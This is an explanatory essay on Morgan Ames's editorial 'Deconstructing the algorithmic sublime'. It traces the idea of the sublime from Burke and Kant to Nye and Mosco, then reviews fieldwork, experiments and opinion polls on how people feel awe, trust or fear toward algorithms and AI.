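# Morgan Ames's "Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime"

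## What the editorial claims and where the idea comes from

"Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime" is a short editorial by Morgan Ames, who studies technology and culture at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in 2018 in the journal Big Data and Society, as the introduction to a set of articles called "Algorithms in Culture". An algorithm is a set of rules for solving a problem or making a decision, usually carried out by a computer. Ames writes in the abstract that public talk of algorithms can encourage awe and terror. The "algorithmic sublime" is this mixture of feelings when it is strong enough to displace reasoning about the algorithm itself. Ames wants readers to look instead at the people and institutions that use algorithms.

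"Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime" is the editorial for a special theme, the journal's term for a set of articles with guest editors. The journal asks guest editors to give an overview of the contributions, and it lists editorials separately from research articles, which go through double-blind peer review. So the piece introduces other people's studies, including fieldwork among people who work with algorithms, and has no data of its own. The account of its argument below is second hand, drawn from the abstract and later writing, chiefly *Influential Machines*, a book on the rhetoric of computing.

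Ames has a degree in computer science and held research jobs at Google, Intel, Nokia and Yahoo before earning a doctorate in communication at Stanford. She is now an associate professor of practice at Berkeley's School of Information. The special theme grew out of a Berkeley faculty working group. According to Representations' *Algorithms in Culture events*, a notice for the group's first public discussion in April 2016, the group was already planning a special section of a journal. In describing the wider project, Ames defines algorithms loosely, as rules that direct the behaviour of machines or humans. This definition removes some of the mystery, since it covers a person following written instructions. She also points out that the word, which comes from the name of the scholar al-Khwarizmi, is more than a thousand years older than the digital computer.

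### The sublime, from storms to cyberspace

Philosophers use "sublime" for the awe mixed with fear that people feel before a storm or a great height, a stronger meaning than the everyday "wonderful". In his 1750s book *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of Our Ideas of the Sublime and Beautiful*, the Irish philosopher Edmund Burke called terror the ruling principle of the sublime. He wrote that its strongest effect is astonishment, in which the object fills the mind so completely that a person can't think of anything else or reason about the object.

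Burke also thought that obscurity makes things more terrible, because danger frightens us less once we know its full extent. This is why, in his account, despots keep out of the public eye and pagan priests kept their temples dark. "It is our ignorance of things that causes all our admiration," he wrote. He thought power could be sublime too, but only if it can hurt us, so a bull can be sublime while an ox, which is just as strong but useful and harmless, cannot. Most of the later argument about algorithms is already in Burke: concealment increases awe, rulers and priests make use of this, and awe stops thought.

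Immanuel Kant borrowed much from Burke but drew a very different conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant describes two forms of the sublime. The mathematical sublime arises from something so large that the imagination cannot take it in. The dynamical sublime arises from a force, such as a volcano or a hurricane, that could crush us but that we watch from safety. In both cases we first feel inadequate, then discover a power in ourselves that the object cannot overcome. We find that we can think of infinity as a whole even though we cannot picture it, and that we can judge ourselves independent of a hurricane even though it could kill us. We take pleasure in this superiority of our own reason, but we reach that pleasure only through the displeasure of feeling inadequate.

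Anyone who uses the word "sublime" in a critique of algorithms has to choose between these accounts. Burke thought overwhelming awe shuts down reasoning, while Kant thought reason prevails by the end of the experience. The algorithmic sublime fits Burke's account because it is a feeling that displaces reasoning, but the two philosophers cannot settle whether people who encounter a computer system react as Burke or as Kant would expect.

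The historian David Nye extended the idea from nature to machines in *American Technological Sublime* (1994). The technological sublime is awe mixed with fear before a machine or technical system, similar to what people once felt before nature or the divine. In *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building*, an essay on Nye's book, Sousa (2010) traces the term to the historian Perry Miller and the critic Leo Marx. Nye was interested less in philosophers than in the crowds that turned out for the Erie Canal, the first railroads, new bridges and skyscrapers, the electrically lit city and the space programme. He kept Kant's two forms of the sublime, classing trains and telegraphs as dynamic and bridges, dams and skyscrapers as mathematical.

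In a passage that the blog essay *An Unexpected Foray Into Awe* (2017) quotes at length, Nye argues that the natural sublime reminds everyone of human limits, whereas the technological sublime divides those who understand and control machines from those who do not. Because people build machines, awe at the locomotive was partly awe at the engineer, and it brought engineers and inventors special privilege. Nye also observed that passengers in a train or visitors at the top of a skyscraper could not see how what they were enjoying had harmed people. Sousa recounts that at the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors and Ford exhibited highways of the future with no noise, pollution or poverty in sight.

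Nye found little resistance to all this, but Sousa is sceptical. Other historians, and Nye in other books, have documented real opposition to new technologies in their early years, so choosing the sublime as a theme probably favours a triumphant story. The feeling also fades as each generation gets used to the machines that amazed the one before and wants something larger or faster. Nye's exception is the atomic bomb, a terror that nobody can get used to.

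In the last step before Ames's editorial, the idea of the sublime was extended from visible structures to electronic networks. James Carey and John Quirk attacked what they called the rhetoric of the electronic sublime, which promised that electricity would by itself bring prosperity, peace and harmony with nature. *Influential Machines* quotes their reply that "Technology is technology", a means of communication and transport and nothing more. Vincent Mosco's *The Digital Sublime* (2004) took a similar approach to promises that cyberspace would abolish distance and flatten political hierarchy, and connected them to the way corporations talked. People can't look at cyberspace the way a crowd looks at a bridge, so what they admire or dread is largely someone's description of it.

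### The argument and its links

Ames takes up Nye and Mosco and applies them to algorithms. By the account in *Influential Machines*, her target is the myth that algorithms are impenetrable black boxes. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot, whether by design or through sheer complexity. With the awe and terror of the abstract added, the argument forms a chain:

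1. A system is too complex to follow, or its owners deliberately hide how it works.
2. People who meet the system, or hear about it, feel awe or terror.
3. The feeling displaces reasoning about what the system does.
4. The people and institutions behind the system drop out of view.

Ames brings those people back into the discussion. According to the abstract, algorithms remain tied to those who define and deploy them and to relations of power. *Influential Machines* describes the method as learning how particular algorithms operate and showing how they and cultural practices shape each other. The book uses surveillance as its example. The stated aim is to "dispel the algorithmic sublime".

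Two of these claims are psychological: that hidden or complex systems arouse awe or terror, and that the feeling crowds out reasoning. They need experiments and surveys that measure the feeling and the reasoning separately. The claims that owners hide their systems on purpose, and that the responsible people then escape attention, are political. The evidence for those comes from contracts, company records, news coverage and long observation of workplaces. Evidence for the psychological claims can't establish the political ones, or vice versa.

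A firm can also escape scrutiny without inspiring awe, for instance when its contract forbids inspection of software that everyone concerned finds dull. And awe can make the makers more prominent, as it did with Nye's engineers, who became heroes while the human costs went unseen. That precedent fits poorly with the last step of the argument. If algorithms follow the pattern of the railroads, the founders and chief scientists will be famous, and the people who go unseen will be those who do the routine work or live with the results, so the argument is stronger if it specifies whom awe hides.

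The sublime involves terror as much as admiration, and Ames objects to both, so the objection also applies to some critics of technology. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* borrows the phrase "algorithmic drama" from the sociologist Malte Ziewitz to describe a story in which algorithms are powerful, inhuman and obscure, and the critic fights on the side of humanity. A scholar who tells that story is not promoting the technology, but still makes the algorithm the main character.

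The "black box" is less simple than the chain makes it look. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) lists several separate problems that scholars put under the name, including opacity, unpredictability, the difficulty of justifying a result, readers' lack of technical knowledge and the size of the calculations. Even if a court orders a company to disclose its code, a vast calculation will still be too large to follow. The paper also criticises the metaphor for presenting algorithms as self-contained things, independent of human perception and intervention. On that view, a researcher who tries to open the box has already accepted that algorithms are self-contained, and will miss the people Ames wants to bring back into the account.

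In *How should we theorize algorithms?*, a 2019 editorial for another special theme of the same journal, Lee and Björklund Larsen ask what researchers could do besides looking "under the hood". One possibility is to ignore the code and watch people interpret an algorithm's output, argue about it and adapt to it. They also note that a researcher who does this may miss what the algorithm's builders designed it to do. Ames's programme covers both how algorithms operate and the culture around them, so it needs some study of the code and some of the people.

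*Influential Machines* agrees that dispelling the myth helps critical thinking, but argues that critics who take this approach treat the sublime almost entirely as a fault. Its counterexample is @censusAmericans, a Twitter bot by Jia Zhang that turned rows of US census data into tiny first-person biographies and posted one every hour. At that pace, it would have taken about 1,760 years to get through the data. The book describes the bot as sublime in a way that raises questions about whose stories count and leaves them open. Zhang also published the code, three short Python scripts, so any awe the bot inspired did not depend on secrecy or complicated programming. One critic's reading of one artwork is weak evidence of how the public reacts to a credit score, but it does show that scale alone may be enough for awe, and that making the workings public may not remove it.

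### Faith in algorithms, faith in laptops

Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor of media studies, had made the case in more openly religious terms in "The Cathedral of Computation", an essay in *The Atlantic* in January 2015. The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* describes the essay's best-known exercise, which is to replace the word "algorithms" with "God" when someone talks about them and see whether the sense changes. Bogost expected that it often would not, and concluded that "algorithmic culture" is more a matter of devotion than of material fact. He described computers as idols and suggested that "algorithmic culture" may be a polite name for "corporate theocracy". In his conclusion, which *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015) quotes, he argued that people can admit that algorithms influence the world, sometimes profoundly, without believing that they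 rule it.

Bogost and Ames want much the same correction, but Bogost's complaint is about belief and Ames's is about a feeling. A driver can trust a navigation app completely, and follow it into a traffic jam, without feeling any awe. If experiments found that algorithms rarely inspire awe, Ames's argument would lose its middle step, but Bogost's charge of misplaced faith could still hold. The substitution test can expose lazy writing about algorithms, but it cannot show what the writer or the reader feels. Plenty of sentences about "the market" would fail it too.

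Ames studies faith in a technology more fully in *The Charisma Machine* (2019), a book about One Laptop per Child. Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab announced the project in 2005, promising that a small, cheap, sturdy laptop would transform the lives of children across the Global South. Ames reports that the laptop never got the hand crank that was meant to power it, and that it was frustrating to use, easy to break and hard to repair. To find out what children did with the laptops, Ames spent seven months observing a well-regarded project of 10,000 laptops in Paraguay, conducted 154 interviews and analysed test scores and breakage logs, mostly in 2010 with a return visit in 2013. Many children rejected the laptop or used it for music, video and games, whereas its designers had imagined young hackers much like their own younger selves. The book's central idea comes from the sociologist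 Max Weber, who used "charismatic authority" to describe the hold a leader has over followers who believe in the leader's exceptional gifts. Ames extends the idea to objects, and finds that the laptop kept its charisma for many people in the technology world despite its failures. Neither fear nor ignorance of the machinery can explain their faith in it, because a child's laptop is neither vast nor terrifying and these admirers knew how computers work.

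## Field studies of people who work with algorithms

The special theme that Ames introduced includes several ethnographies, studies in which a researcher spends a long time watching and talking to people in their own setting. The authors discussed their papers, which all took a social or cultural approach, at a workshop in Berkeley in 2016, as Geiger (2017) recounts in *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*. They studied systems of the 2010s, such as dashboards that count a news site's readers, risk scores for defendants, Facebook's news feed, and Wikipedia's bots. People couldn't converse with these systems, so the findings don't necessarily apply to generative AI.

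### Newsrooms and courts

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, compared newsrooms and criminal courts, two kinds of workplace that have little in common. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. In 2015 Christin also began to study four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Christin interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence attorneys and probation officers.

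The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people visit each article, how long they spend on it and how often they share it. Managers put the software on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. The courts had risk-assessment tools, which use a defendant's criminal history, social background and other variables to estimate how likely they are to reoffend or miss a court date while on bail. Supporters hoped these tools would relieve crowded jails by identifying low-risk defendants whom the courts could release.

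In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin calls the gap between an algorithm's intended and actual effects at work "decoupling", and finds it in both settings. Managers described their organisations as modern and data-driven, while many of the people who were supposed to use the tools resisted them. Some dragged their feet, like the writer who had access to the traffic figures but found them stressful and tried not to look. Some gamed the tools to get the result they wanted. Others criticised them openly. One former prosecutor preferred to look at people's actual behaviour, because a score is only as good as its data, and those data were controversial.

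Stress and scepticism are very different from awe. Many court employees also doubted the tools because for-profit companies had created some of them, so these employees had not lost sight of the makers. But Christin studied professionals who encountered the software at work and had their own judgement to defend. If Nye is right that the sublime fades with familiarity, they are the people least likely to show it. A defendant who hears a risk score read out in court might react very differently. Christin's later book, *Metrics at Work*, is also about professionals. A review published by the LSE (2021) describes it as a five-year comparison of two online media organisations.

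A tool that people resist can still do harm or good. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who brought up risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. These judges had heavy caseloads and few resources, and they had to protect the public while restricting defendants as little as possible, all under public scrutiny. Risk scores helped ease these tensions. This supports the political half of Ames's argument but not the psychological half, since a judge can use a score's authority to justify a decision without feeling anything about the algorithm behind it. Research on these tools now extends well beyond Christin's four courts. Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work and on visits to eight jurisdictions.

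### Facebook and the news

Publishers that depended on Facebook for traffic could hardly ignore it the way a writer could ignore a dashboard. In *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018), Caplan and boyd argue that Facebook's algorithms made news organisations more alike. They take the word "isomorphism" from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who used it to describe how organisations under the same conditions come to resemble one another. In their theory, the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it. Caplan and boyd rely on company announcements, press reports and other people's research rather than their own fieldwork.

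They describe three pressures, starting with coercion. In 2013 Facebook's news feed favoured stories with many likes and comments, and that October the company announced that its referrals to media sites had grown by more than 170% in a year. BuzzFeed, which wrote headlines and stories for easy sharing, reported growth of 855%. In August 2014 Facebook changed the algorithm to counter clickbait, using measures such as how long people spent reading an article. Upworthy, which had done well early on under the old rules, lost 46% of its referral traffic over two months. Its head, Eli Pariser, then changed how the company measured success, moving towards the reading time that Facebook now rewarded.

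Because publishers could not predict Facebook's next change, they then copied whoever seemed to be coping. In a 2014 report, The New York Times held up BuzzFeed, ESPN and Quartz as examples, and Tribune Publishing renamed itself "tronc" and presented itself as a technology company. The remaining pressure came from professional norms, as employers encouraged journalists to learn to code and to use numbers to show their worth. Caplan and boyd concede that nobody knows how much of this change in journalists' work is due to Facebook, and pressure to learn digital skills was already affecting journalism training in the 1990s.

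The Upworthy case is persuasive because the rule change, the loss and the response follow one another closely. The claim about the whole industry is harder to assess because some news organisations responded much less than others, and Caplan and boyd leave the reasons to future research. Their account doesn't contradict Christin's, since employees can avoid looking at a number even when their employer's survival depends on it. But it does show the limits of foot-dragging, because ignoring the dashboard doesn't remove pressure that comes from outside the organisation.

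Caplan and boyd want people to think of algorithms as closer to bureaucracies than to intelligent machines. Algorithms and bureaucracies both sort people and things into fixed categories, and both are presented as more objective than an individual's judgement. Like Ames, Caplan and boyd hope that a plainer description will calm some fears and make criticism more precise. They doubt that access to the code alone would achieve much, because Facebook can change its algorithm quickly and with wide effects.

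They also see a limit to the comparison. The clerks who run a bureaucracy have to understand some of it, and they can question it or blow the whistle. In an algorithmic system, code does much of the clerks' work, so fewer people understand the whole and fewer are in a position to object. Someone who dismisses an algorithm as mere paperwork could therefore underestimate it. Endacott and Leonardi, who study organisations and communication, extend the worry to AI tools that make decisions on people's behalf. They argue that such tools will make working practices more alike even where managers aren't knowingly responding to what goes on in their industry. This prediction comes from theory, and testing it would take fieldwork in many organisations.

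### Human judgement inside the software

Nick Seaver, an anthropologist, studied people who build music recommendation systems. In a contribution to the special theme, Seaver objects to the theme's title, "Algorithms in culture", because it suggests a technical object that enters culture from outside. Seaver proposes studying algorithms *as* culture, made up of what people do, prefer and argue about. A computer scientist may treat an algorithm as an idea that stays the same however someone programs it, and a campaigner for accountability may treat it as a system whose workings are hidden. Seaver suggests that an ethnographer can study the whole untidy arrangement of people and code.

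In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver describes software as a fabric that people hold together stitch by stitch. At each step, someone responds to the system's output and may reject it for reasons outside the code, such as personal taste, a bias built into the organisation or a formal test the system has to pass. Staff rework the software when a public scandal breaks, an important metric crashes or a manager gets a bad recommendation. They see their human sensitivity as essential to the job.

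If Seaver is right, "the algorithm decided" is nearly always shorthand for a long series of decisions by employees. Music is a favourable example for this argument, though, because nobody can say what makes a good recommendation without appealing to taste, and staff have an obvious interest in stressing their own sensitivity. Human involvement is also different from accountability, since a manager who gets a bad song can have the system changed, while a listener can probably only skip it.

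Other articles in the theme find choices of this kind in public administration and design. In *Algorhythmic governance*, Coletta and Kitchin (2017) examine how sensors and algorithms measure and regulate the rhythms of a city. In Dublin, somebody has to choose how often noise and air quality sensors record, and that choice affects what city managers can see and act on. Kyle Kubler writes about French police software, and Eric Baumer about methods for designing algorithms.

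### Open code on Wikipedia

Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, shows that Wikipedia's algorithms are not easy to understand even though anyone can read the software, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to understanding algorithms. Geiger had edited Wikipedia since 2004 and began formal fieldwork there in 2008. The fieldwork included thousands of hours of editing, a three-month internship at the Wikimedia Foundation and running a bot, a program that edits pages or handles requests automatically. In July 2017 bots made about 20% of all edits to articles on the English-language site.

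At a conference in Hong Kong in August 2013, Geiger started an article about saveMLAK, a Japanese wiki for responding to the 2011 earthquake. Four minutes later, another editor used a semi-automated tool to nominate it for deletion. Geiger knew which tag to add in reply, but an administrator deleted the article before the tag went through. Geiger complained on Twitter, and one of the many administrators in the conference hall restored the article three minutes after its deletion. A newcomer would have had the same access to the code and the written rules, but would not have known about the tag or had friends in the room.

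Geiger builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical skill and by the complexity of machine learning. Geiger adds a fourth cause, the difficulty of learning an organisation's culture. Geiger also cites figures showing that, among newcomers who made good contributions, between 25% and 35% of those who joined Wikipedia in 2003–2006 were still editing two months later, compared with only 5% of those who joined in 2010, after the new tools had arrived. Other things changed on Wikipedia in those years, so the tools may not explain the whole decline.

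Most of the people Geiger tried to teach gave up in frustration. A professor who wanted to correct an article lost interest after hearing how many steps a bot-assisted request would take. As in the first step of Ames's argument, these people met a system they could not follow, but it bored or annoyed them. Opacity evidently doesn't lead to awe by itself. Something else has to be present as well, perhaps scale or the promises people make for a system.

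### Faith among developers

Thomas, Nafus and Sherman (2018), in *Algorithms as fetish*, come closest to the religious language that Bogost used, which they heard from people who build the technology. Suzanne Thomas conducted 43 interviews in North America and East Asia with professionals in computer vision, the field that develops software to interpret images. Dawn Nafus and Jamie Sherman worked for three years with the Quantified Self, a community of people who collect data about their own bodies and habits. Thomas and colleagues report that people spoke of false promises when an algorithm failed, and of magic and faith when it succeeded.

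A fetish, in this sense, is an object that people credit with powers it doesn't have by itself. One example is a robotic vacuum cleaner, which comes with the promise of a clean home but whose software works with snapshots taken along its route. *Building on Thomas et al.'s "Algorithms as fetish"*, a page of excerpts and commentary, explains how this happens. The object gains capabilities beyond its own properties when people in different positions meet, such as an engineer and a customer. People then mistake the social and economic results for properties of the algorithm. This mistake makes possible things that might not otherwise have happened. For instance, an investor who believes in a product may pay for the work that eventually makes it useful.

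Thomas and colleagues treat the fetish as a kind of social contract, and don't regard the believers as naive or themselves as wiser. Their position is awkward for Ames, because if inflated promises help people cooperate, dispelling them does harm as well as good. Scholars also risk seeing devotion everywhere. *From data fetishism to quantifying selves* (2017), another ethnography of the Quantified Self, disputes the common idea that self-trackers love numbers because numbers seem true and objective, and finds that they value their data in other ways too. It is about faith in data rather than algorithms, but the warning applies to both.

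Faith among developers rules out the simplest version of the idea that knowledge dispels awe, in which anyone who learns how an algorithm works stops believing in it. Ames had already found such faith among the laptop's admirers. But a developer may understand the code perfectly and still have to guess whether customers will want the product or whether it will work in a cluttered house, and faith about those matters isn't ignorance of the algorithm. Faith is also not the same as awe. Thomas and colleagues had no comparison group, so the public might have been far more credulous than the 43 professionals.

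In deep learning, which trains large networks on examples, even engineers who wrote every line of a program can be unable to explain a particular result. In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer-vision laboratories, Engdahl notes that people often describe such systems as black boxes that challenge engineers' control. *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024) uses the term "enchanted determinism", coined by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect deep truths about people. Experts can talk this way too, since they don't fully understand the systems either.

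This fieldwork cannot show how common awe of algorithms is. A few newsrooms, several courts and 43 interviews are enough to establish that people shape what algorithms do, but they are not a sample of the public, and the researchers did not set out to measure awe. They also did not compare readers' awe before and after reading about the people behind an algorithm, so these studies do not test whether Ames's remedy reduces it.

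## Experiments and surveys on awe, trust and fear

The special theme also includes an experiment on how the public reacts to algorithms. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) analysed online survey answers from 228 people in the United States, collected in September 2016. Each read about one of four workplace decisions: assigning a factory worker to check a machine part, calling in a coffee shop barista at a few hours' notice, choosing applicants for a technology company to interview, or evaluating a call centre employee from recordings of calls. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a manager had made the decision, and the others read that an algorithm had. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how far they trusted the manager or algorithm to decide well.

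| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling work | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences for assigning and scheduling work are small enough to be due to chance, but those for hiring and evaluation are large. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer at hiring and evaluation, because it has no favourites, but they found it less fair.

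The participants' written explanations show distrust rather than awe. They thought an algorithm would choose applicants by keywords, overlook a good personality or misjudge an employee who joked with a customer. Some found it demeaning for a machine to judge a person, and one wrote that the applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine". These are complaints about a tool too crude for the job, and awe of Burke's kind would have stopped the participants from reasoning about its faults in this way.

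Lee did not set out to detect awe, however. The questions about feelings covered happiness, joy, pride, disappointment, anger and frustration, so only the written answers could have revealed awe or terror. Before the questions, participants in the algorithm groups also read a definition of an algorithm as a set of rules that a computer follows. This is close to the plain description Ames prefers, and it may have removed some of the mystery. The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 30 people for each version of each story.

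### Bad news from a machine

Lee's stories leave out whether the applicant got an interview or the employee a good evaluation. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) varied the outcome across six experiments with 2,794 participants, including students in Asia and working adults in the United States and elsewhere. In one experiment, 421 Americans imagined a dispute with a colleague over who deserved a bonus. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it, for or against them. When they won, they rated the manager and the AI about equally fair. When they lost, they rated the AI about half a point fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, and this made them more willing to accept the decision.

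Other experiments in the series gave similar results. Participants who imagined causing a car accident at work thought the AI fairer than the manager when the decision was to fire them, but not when it was to suspend them for three months or let them off. In another experiment, students took a dot-clicking test, and all heard that their practice score was unsatisfactory and they had to do five more rounds. They thought the judge fairer if they believed it was an AI than if they believed it was a research assistant. Students who thought the judge fairer also tended to score higher in the final round. Choi and Chao attributed the AI's advantage to people's belief that it has no emotions.

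These results seem to contradict Lee's, and the kind of task cannot explain the difference, since settling a dispute between colleagues surely takes as much human skill as choosing applicants. One likely reason is the wording of the questions. Lee asked how fair it was to the worker that an algorithm made the decision. Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial, and the last two are qualities people most readily attribute to machines. Several of Lee's participants also called the algorithm unbiased, but most still objected because they thought it would miss things.

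*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim, Puntoni and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern in eleven studies of consumers. People were less pleased with good news, such as an accepted application, when it came from an algorithm, and the difference shrank when the news was bad. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants hope to gain something, whereas employees in a dispute fear losing what they have. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

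Choi and Chao did not measure awe in any of the six experiments, and thinking a machine cold and impartial is very different from being overwhelmed by it. The results fit Bogost's complaint about misplaced faith better than Ames's account of a feeling. They also suggest that the people responsible for a system can escape attention even when no one feels awe, because an employee who thinks a decision is fair has less reason to ask who set up the system. In a summary for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) warn that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation". They add that companies may neglect to audit AI because it already seems fair.

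The last experiment resembles a test of Ames's remedy, though for faith in AI's fairness rather than awe. All 1,092 participants lost the bonus, and about a third of them first read that AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Choi and Chao report that, with this warning, the AI no longer had a significant advantage over the manager. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their analysis compares each group with the average of all three rather than directly with the others. By their figures, the AI scored about 0.3 points above the manager without the warning, and with the warning its lead was roughly half as large. They found no significant difference between the two AI groups. The summary for managers overstates this result with the claim that people who read the warning "no longer believed that the AI's judgment was impartial".

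### Knowledge, magic and awe

The closest test of the editorial's psychological claims comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked whether people who know less about AI are more or less willing to use it. They defined AI literacy as objective knowledge of how AI works and usually measured it with a multiple-choice test rather than self-ratings. In four small surveys, between 64% and 74% of people predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

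Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Their first study compared a survey of attitudes to AI in 27 countries with an index of each country's AI talent, based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. A country with twice the talent score of another had, on average, about 6 percentage points less enthusiasm for AI, or just under 4 points after they adjusted for income, education and life expectancy. This is the weakest of the seven studies, because the number of specialists in a country is a poor measure of what its average citizen knows.

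The other studies tested individuals. Among 234 American undergraduates, those with lower scores were more inclined to use a chatbot for written assignments. Among 401 people online, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months, even after adjustment for general knowledge and general attitudes to technology. In another study, 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do tasks such as inventing a recipe or writing a funny story. For every five more questions people got right out of 25, their preference was about half a point closer to the human on a seven-point scale.

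Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems more magical to them. People who don't know how a program can write a joke without a sense of humour may be astonished that it does, while people who know about training data and pattern matching are not. To test this, they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as that AI seems like wizardry, and then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a third measurement could account for the link between two others. A sense of magic may explain the link if people who know less find AI more magical and if, among people who know the same amount, those who find AI more magical are keener to use it.

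In the US sample, the sense of magic accounted for about a tenth to a third of the link, so most of it must have had other causes. A later study of 1,000 people added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps or made their jaw drop. In that study, the path from low knowledge through magic and awe to enthusiasm was about as large as the whole link, but the link was small. Participants who got five more of the 17 knowledge questions right were only about 0.2 points less enthusiastic on a seven-point scale. The difference in awe was larger, at about 0.7 points.

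This is good evidence for one part of Ames's argument, since people who understood AI less did feel more awe. But the study also complicates the argument, because the same people rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. In a smaller follow-up with 26 tasks, they rated AI neither more nor less capable than others did. So their awe did not come simply from overestimating what AI can do, and a campaign that only corrected exaggerated claims about its abilities might not reduce their awe.

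The same group felt more awe and more fear, a combination very close to the sublime as Nye and Ames describe it. They were also keener on a technology that they thought less capable and more dangerous, which is at least consistent with a feeling that overrides judgement. But Tully and colleagues did not measure how well anyone reasoned. Someone might also have good reasons to use a tool that they consider limited and fear in the long run, for instance because it is free and saves an evening's work.

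In the final study, ignorance went with enthusiasm for AI only when the tasks seemed to need human qualities. Tully and colleagues randomly gave 1,006 consumers one of two lists of tasks from the same ten fields. The first list had such tasks, including writing an opinion piece and counselling the dying, while the second had tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, such as checking facts for a news outlet or analysing medical test results. People with five more correct answers were about 0.6 points less keen on AI with the first list but about 0.4 points keener with the second. The result fits the idea that magic depends on a machine appearing to do something human, although the researchers did not measure magic or awe. It also helps to explain why the 2010s software in the fieldwork, such as a traffic dashboard or a risk score, aroused so little wonder.

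All of these studies measured the knowledge people already had, and none randomly assigned participants to learn about AI. Something else associated with low scores could therefore explain the results, and keen users may just be more willing to call AI magical. Careless answers could also produce some of the pattern. A person who clicks at random will do badly on the test and average near the middle of the rating scales. They will therefore seem more enthusiastic than attentive people about using AI for tasks where attentive people want a human, and more reluctant on tasks where attentive people are happy to use AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, which reduce this problem but may not remove it.

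In one supplementary study of 1,032 people, the researchers tried to create the sense of magic directly. Some participants read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music and others about its practicality and efficiency. They then said how likely they were to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. The wording made no significant difference. This counts against the claim that awed public talk changes how people behave, although one short paragraph is very little exposure compared with years of advertising and news. The researchers also did not check whether the magical wording made anyone feel awe.

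Tully and colleagues, writing for marketers, note that explaining AI to the public may make it less appealing. They suggest that companies could promote "an aura of magic" to customers who know little about AI, but warn against exploiting these customers. If they are right about the psychology, some sellers have a commercial reason to keep the awe that Ames wants to dispel. But knowledge alone may not dispel it, since the computer-vision professionals in the fieldwork also talked of magic and faith.

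### Fear in opinion polls

Ames objects to fear as well as awe, and the best evidence on how many people fear AI comes from opinion polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five US surveys that recruited people at random and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In the survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since.

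The sublime is a mixture of feelings, so the most relevant answer in the Pew survey may be that people are equally concerned and excited. In 2026, 37% of Americans gave this answer, down from 45% in 2021. The fit is loose, because people can give this answer even if both feelings are mild.

Fear of AI can be much more extreme than that. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Roser gives the question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because the question asks what AI "could potentially" do, even someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred might well be very concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*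 (Jain, 2026) reports that when a survey of 3,008 registered voters asked about likelihood instead, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

Only 6% of the voters in that survey named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. A danger that people rank below ordinary political concerns does not grip them as Burke's terror would, however grave they say it is. People's behaviour also suggests this. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, yet 51% used it for research, and only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. People who were terrified of AI, or in awe of it, would probably not treat it as a useful but unreliable assistant.

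The polls also give little support to the idea that fear makes people forget who is behind the technology. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself as a threat. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Most respondents evidently had companies and users in mind as well as machines.

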